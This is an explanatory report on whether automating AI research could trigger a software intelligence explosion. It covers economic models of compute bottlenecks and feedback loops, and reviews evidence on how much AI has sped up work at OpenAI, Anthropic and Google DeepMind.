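In March 2024, Forethought interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that each employee at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the 900-fold increase in labour. In this scenario, the company had extra chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate. The scenario is therefore more favourable to progress than one with fixed compute.

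Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips. Their estimates of the overall speedup still differed widely:

- The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two years, and 30 years of progress to take ten.
- Another expected five years of progress in 18 months.
- A third expected three years of progress in one year, and ten years of progress in one or two.
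- A fourth expected three years of progress in under four months, but thought ten years of progress would still take three or four.
- The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three.

With a = 0.5, speedups of 2, 10 and 20 correspond to elasticities of about 0.5, 0.83 and 0.93. The match is loose because the formula counts 30 copies as the same amount of labour as one copy that thinks 30 times as fast. The fast copy is more useful when each thought depends on the one before, but it waits just as long for a training run.

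The five interviewees are a very small sample drawn from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They also spoke before any agent could do a day's research. But they knew how research at these companies worked, and none expected either a speedup close to 300-fold or no speedup at all.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

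Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is the best-known reply to the bottleneck argument. Writers at Epoch AI had taken an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed. He accepts that compute could eventually limit progress, but thinks the limit is much higher.

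Several of his replies amount to saying that K can rise even when the number of chips doesn't, because researchers can learn more from each chip. The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so if agents learned twice as much from every hour of GPU time, the ceilings of 2 and 32 would become 4 and 64.

**Smaller experiments.** Agents could test ideas on small models and predict what would happen on large ones. Researchers already do this for some questions, but some methods work only on large models. One interviewed researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The five researchers estimated that smaller experiments would speed up experimental work by anywhere from 5% to a factor of ten.

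Davidson also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving, which is some evidence that such experiments are not essential. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, and the leading companies may have run as many experiments as before while the world total fell.

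*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed this question. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper calls the evidence on compute mixed and says more data is needed to settle whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. So this reply is important and plausible, but unproven.

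**Better choice of experiments.** The L in the formula is the number of workers, regardless of how good they are, but better researchers waste fewer experiments. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this directly by giving models and human experts eight unpublished AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Every attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 GPU. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

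That would raise the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 from 2 to 4.6. The gain is also in serial compute, so the model reaches the same result in less than half the time on the same chip. A company can't get the same benefit by buying 2.3 times as many chips, because extra chips let it run more experiments at once but don't let it learn from the results and start the next round any sooner.

Since December 2025, this advantage in compute has doubled about every three months among the leading models. Their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring compute, have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the advantage may be smaller in research without these features. Even so, this reply is sound, and it is the only one whose effect has been measured.

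**More efficient code.** If an improved algorithm trains the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Davidson thinks this undermines the bottleneck argument, which assumes that an essential input stays fixed. His argument works for experiments on models of a given ability, but fails if researchers need experiments near the frontier, because the improved algorithm also makes the company's largest models more capable. In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, the number of near-frontier experiments therefore stays the same.

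Companies can also shift towards work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose) or improving the tools around a model. One interviewed researcher said fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. Davidson argues that progress can continue as long as at least one such approach works. Such work probably helps for a while, but nobody knows how much these methods can achieve without a better underlying model.

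Davidson also points out that most estimates of elasticity measure what happens within a year or so, and that longer studies find values closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. He thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks. That is much the same as assuming that Trammell's P can rise quickly, and how quickly it can rise is the other half of the problem.

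His least convincing reply is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. Many people share that intuition, but he admits that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling.

### When the inputs change by orders of magnitude

Economists typically estimate these elasticities in places where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Applying them to a 900-fold change in labour, let alone a millionfold one, goes far beyond that range. Davidson calls such an extrapolation heroic, and Chan and colleagues similarly note that economists have checked growth models only against growth of a few percent a year.

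This objection holds, but if it rules out using the formula to show a ceiling of 2, it also rules out optimists using it to show a speedup of 30.

The formula is symmetric, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed amount of labour. We can partly check this against history, because research compute per employee has grown enormously since 2014. If the elasticity of substitution between raw compute and labour were as low as 0.5, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and more compute should now be nearly useless. The DeepMind researcher who expected a fivefold speedup from ten times the compute plainly disagreed. A sceptic can avoid this objection by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, since their number has not grown in the same way.

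Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, 900 times the labour could make progress anywhere from 10 to 30 times faster. He concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages, but could well do so after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

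Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Only a handful of companies could run this second test at the frontier, because it would require paying for a frontier training run.

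## Could automated AI research keep accelerating itself?

In the previous section's example, a company's research labour rose 900-fold and then stayed at that level. In practice it would keep growing, because AI researchers produce better AI software. If a new algorithm lets each agent run on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many agents, which can all look for the next improvement. Other improvements make each agent faster or more capable.

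Improvements get harder to find over time, so this loop may not lead to the explosion that I. J. Good thought was certain. If the AI workforce grows quickly enough to make up for that, progress speeds up without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, each improvement takes longer than the last.

### More researchers, harder problems

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show when progress would speed up or slow down. One AI writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the resulting four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes 1.5 times as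 many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over 1. Progress accelerates whenever a doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The simplest mathematical version uses a software level A, where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is research labour, c is a constant, λ is the parallelization penalty from the previous section, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers doubles the software at regular intervals forever. If β is 0.5, each doubling slows the same group to about 71% of its previous pace, because 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71.

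Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ − β).

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the company needs 1.78 times as much labour after each doubling to keep up its pace. It gets twice as much, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, the company needs 2.52 times as much but still gets only twice as much, so the next doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes three months.

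| β | Labour needed to keep up the pace | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 times | 0.93 | 22 months | 2 times the starting pace |
| 0.6 | 2 times | 1 | 30 months | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 2.52 times | 1.15 | 61 months | a quarter of the starting pace |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and even the fading loop completes them in five years. In the accelerating case, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, which economists call a singularity. Real software can't improve without limit, so the formula has to fail before then.

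### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Researchers call this ratio r, the returns to research effort. It is 1.2 in one of the two worked cases and 0.75 in the other. r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Economists can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If software improves at a steady rate while the workforce grows, the extra labour must be just offsetting the rising difficulty of the problems, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and the workforce doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.33. This method gives only the ratio, so to get β we must also assume a value for λ.

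Eth and Davidson rely most on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures measure efficiency and mostly miss gains in what AI can do, so Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year, and the extra chips may have produced some of the progress credited to the researchers. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it.

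The speed of software progress is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when all stages of training are included. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff gives an r of about 0.5 at the low end and 2.7 at the high end. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether the loop would accelerate, although more of the published central estimates are above 1 than below it.

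### How much progress could fit into a year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) tries to estimate the size of such an explosion. It starts from the 900-fold increase in labour described in the previous section and holds compute for experiments constant. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, the value at which scarce compute puts no upper limit on progress.

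Their median estimate of r is 1.2. They start with the image-recognition figure of 1.4, double it because efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it again, to about 4, to account for improvements made after the main training run. Then they reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse before AI can do all the research. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and the acceleration would fade. The doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, so I'd treat 1.2 as a careful guess.

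They then ran many simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The simulations gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40% and 10%.

These forecasts depend heavily on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of progress to match three years of overall AI progress. A company whose software progress became six times faster and stayed at that rate would do this in one year, with no further acceleration. Fitting ten years of overall AI progress into one year would require an average speedup of 20,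 which is much harder to reach unless software progress keeps accelerating.

If every parameter in the equations has its median value, the pace of progress peaks only about 16% above its level just after the initial jump, then falls. Three years of progress still takes only about ten months. A company could therefore make dramatic progress in a year even if the feedback loop added little.

### More copies and fewer human tasks

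In the models so far, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Better software helps by raising efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can do, so raising it is like having more copies of the AI. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do.

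An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more copies, but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, an unlimited number of agents that could do half the tasks would raise research effort at most about sixfold. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, agents can take on more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across all of it.

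Suppose a 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an explosion requires

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When η = 1, the efficiency condition is the same as in the simple model, r > 1. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because plentiful work on automated tasks can then partly make up for scarce human work.

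Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio by comparing efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The capability ratio, 3.45, comes from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more compute.

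Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency improved, an explosion happened in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

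The capability estimate is probably less secure than the figure of 3.45 makes it look. It treats 96 test tasks as a fair sample of AI research, and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The messier work that METR's tests leave out may be the last that AI learns to do. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and because it always reserves some tasks for people, it can't show what happens after full automation.

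### Feedback from chips and money

A software loop too weak to sustain itself might still accelerate with help from other loops. AI can help design better chips, and AI companies can spend their revenue on more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback between fields of research and the feedback from reinvested output together overcome diminishing returns.

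Cunningham and colleagues give a simplified version of this condition, in which each loop has a strength and growth accelerates if the strengths add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade if it were the only loop. If reinvested revenue added 0.3, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. That condition is the main weakness of the argument, because nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long. The result also depends on society continuing to turn higher output into research and equipment.

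Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop is the least likely of the three to do so, but it could cause the most sudden change, because a company can start using better software almost immediately, while better chips and new factories usually take years.

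### What would make the loop fade

A loop that fades slowly can still produce a lot of progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double just after full automation. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

There is a limit to how efficient AI software can become. To guess how far away it is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a brain does about 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning, and suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think better training data and learning algorithms could go well beyond that, and put the total room for improvement at a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.

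They admit this range involves a lot of guesswork. For comparison, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 100-fold over three years, and they know of no historical gain that was much larger. In their model, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on.

Some parts of AI development will also reach their limits before others. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level chip code already running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Amdahl's law also limits the gains. If AI makes half of a training run a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until a part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

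**Training time.** The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a new model can't be used for research until its training ends. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for instance, the company could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their results hardly changed. But under that rule, a three-month run would have to take about 11 days once progress was eight times as fast. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go. Fine-tuning a finished model would avoid most of the wait, for as long as it keeps producing improvements.

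More efficient training is less useful without good data. In coding and mathematics, a model can produce its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test. Chan and colleagues expect this method to suit AI research too, while biology may need slow and expensive feedback from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising AI software but improves more slowly at most other work. AI research could then greatly accelerate itself without having a comparable effect on the economy.

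Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the research to understand a result, check that a new model is safe or assess legal risk. A company that kept any of these steps would have to wait for its staff to do them, as it already does when people check agents' work. The limits from compute and parallel work, including the ceiling Trammell describes, would slow its research further.

### How strong the loop is now

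AI already helps improve AI, but an ordinary feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. Engineers have long used better chips to design still better ones. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and said in 2026 that "we are not there yet".

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the current loop is to sustaining itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In their model, progress would accelerate without more chips or people if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out, so the loop is roughly 60% as strong as it needs to be.

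They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their own work. They think the figure has been rising recently and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

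## How much has AI sped up work inside AI companies so far?

AI has made coding and routine experiments much faster at the leading AI companies, but its effect on how quickly their models improve is smaller and much less certain. The best outside estimate comes from METR, which thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, although its figures range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Google DeepMind looked for a speedup in its own progress and found none it could measure.

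The companies also count different things. METR distinguishes research inputs, such as the work agents do, from the output, which is better models. A company can count inputs every week, but better models take months of research and training. Human work and extra compute also contribute to those models, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

### OpenAI's agents and experiments

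OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. The ratio was below one before June, so it more than tripled over the summer. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure adds up the running time of every agent, including subagents started by other agents. If an agent hands a job to four subagents and each rereads the same files, the total running time rises even if the job finishes no sooner. The ratio is therefore only weak evidence of how much more researchers achieve, though it is good evidence of how heavily they use agents.

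OpenAI also found that researchers who ran experiments in August ran more of them per person than in any month since January 2025, when the company started keeping track. They were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, much more, but the company also had far more compute, which would have let them run more experiments without any help from AI. OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster too, but warns that code output, though easy to count, is hard to relate to progress.

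OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which is modelled on the database economists use to describe about 1,000 American jobs. The list covers deciding what to work on, designing, building and running it, and analysing and communicating the results. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every type of task, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. This share would understate any part agents played in planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. However, OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

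Some of the most convincing evidence is indirect. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI doesn't think they took those questions to another channel run by people. When an agent answers such a question, it saves time for both the researcher and the colleague who would have helped.

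OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People still had to steer long tasks a lot, stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded unaided on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in November, double the 23% in March.

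Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only a quarter of complex coding tasks on inference software. Researchers also complained that agents wrote poor code. Such code can pass its tests and still take up a week of someone's time months later, and neither running time nor success rates include that extra work.

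### Anthropic's code and Claude's judgment

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. That figure counts only code that reaches production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, so comparing such percentages between companies is risky.

Anthropic engineers each merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The amount started rising in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure ignores the code's quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good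 by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

Claude also needs less help than before. Anthropic uses another copy of Claude to judge whether each coding session succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little else, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

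Choosing what to study is harder to judge than finding a bug. To test how well Claude does it, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the human's idea or the model's was better. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026.

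Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model with these scores would win about 42% of the time. Claude may already be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but these results don't support letting it choose a project's direction alone.

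In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It grades research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) writes that when AI moves from collaborating to leading, it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as where to take the research.

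In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got these numbers. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade.

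The obvious weakness is that Claude was both investigator and judge. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project, a second copy may well make the same mistake. Written records also probably leave out much of the thinking people do alone or in conversation. A fairly small change in how people work can move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", so the index could rise from 1% to 26% without a comparable increase in productivity. Still, the rise is large enough that something important probably changed in those six months.

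### How much faster the whole process gets

Amdahl's law explains how all of this can be true while overall progress speeds up only a little. Let p be the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. If the rest takes as long as before, then

speedup of the whole = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, which makes it 5.3 times faster. The tenth of the work that AI doesn't speed up then takes more than half the time. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the whole would be only ten times faster.

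| Share of the work AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

People at AI companies still have to review code, decide what to work on and wait for compute. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, prototypes and tools than the company can pursue, so people have to spend time choosing among them. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

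p is a share of people's time, not the share of code that AI writes. An AI can write 75% of a company's code and save almost no time if engineers spend as long specifying, reading and fixing that code as they used to spend writing it.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing about 75% of new code, but that the company's audit had found no measurable speedup in AI progress. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible even if agents are very good at coding. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law each researcher gets about 1.56 times as much done.

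Researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the earlier case where the elasticity of substitution is 1. With this formula, 1.56 times the labour makes software progress about 1.28 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is only about 14% faster.

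A company making 14% faster progress would do a year's work in ten and a half months. Its models' scores also depend on release dates, choice of benchmarks and the size of training runs, so the company could easily miss a change that small. Google DeepMind's result is good evidence against a doubling in the pace of progress there, but is compatible with a modest speedup.

By the same arithmetic, if the 26% of work that Claude leads in Anthropic's index used to take 26% of people's time and now took none, work overall would be 1.35 times as fast. People still supervise that work, which lowers the figure, but Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, which raises it.

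We can also estimate the speedup from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce, if we assume that each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, and that AI helps only with the code. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, AI could at most double their output, even if coding now took no time, because the other work would take as long as before. Output could rise eightfold only if coding used to take at least seven eighths of their time.

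That seems too high for a research company, so either Claude has also sped up the other work, or engineers now write more code for each useful result. Both are probably true. Now that code is easier to produce, a team can try ideas it would once have rejected as too much trouble, and most of those ideas may be no good.

METR's Thomas Kwa has modelled how the eightfold increase in code would affect research speed, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If code can partly replace other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and half the weight on code, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The gain could be much smaller if the extra code mostly has little value.

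### What people report and what METR measured

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have been working on anyway, so the estimate leaves out the many jobs that people use Claude for but would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that.

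Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because respondents may not have thought hard about the biases in their answers. A 2025 METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gives good reason for that caution. METR had experienced programmers work on software projects they knew well and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

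The trial provides almost no evidence of how useful agents are now, because the developers used early-2025 tools, which needed far more supervision than today's, on code they knew unusually well. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. They remember watching an agent write a file in seconds more easily than the 20 minutes they spent correcting it.

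Developers in the trial overestimated how fast they worked with AI, relative to working without it, by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, which is still large. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people using much better tools.

METR has also criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

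Tests with a fixed goal avoid relying on self-reports, but they measure a narrow skill. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing the models is more useful, and shows very fast improvement at work with a clear target.

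### Are Anthropic's models improving faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure the output of AI-assisted research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, looking at Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

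METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Its models gained as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before that.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and models. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors, which would make its progress look faster than the whole field's.

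*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists further reasons for doubt that METR gave. The speedup may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger. METR's team disagreed about some of the results. Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors.

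METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present speedup to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli objects that this leaves out compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic's research labour and its compute for experiments both doubled relative to their earlier trends, software progress would be twice as fast under the formula above, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. After allowing for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

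METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of the progress made with those chips. Tadepalli's lower share is more useful for predicting what more AI labour would do with a fixed stock of chips.

His objection also helps explain how overall progress could have doubled. If software accounts for half of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would take more than seven times the research labour if compute for experiments stayed the same, well above even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If compute also tripled, three times the labour would be enough. The reported gain, reduced to 2.7-fold to allow for exaggeration, would by itself make overall progress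 about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's figure with other companies' models included, but the inputs are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

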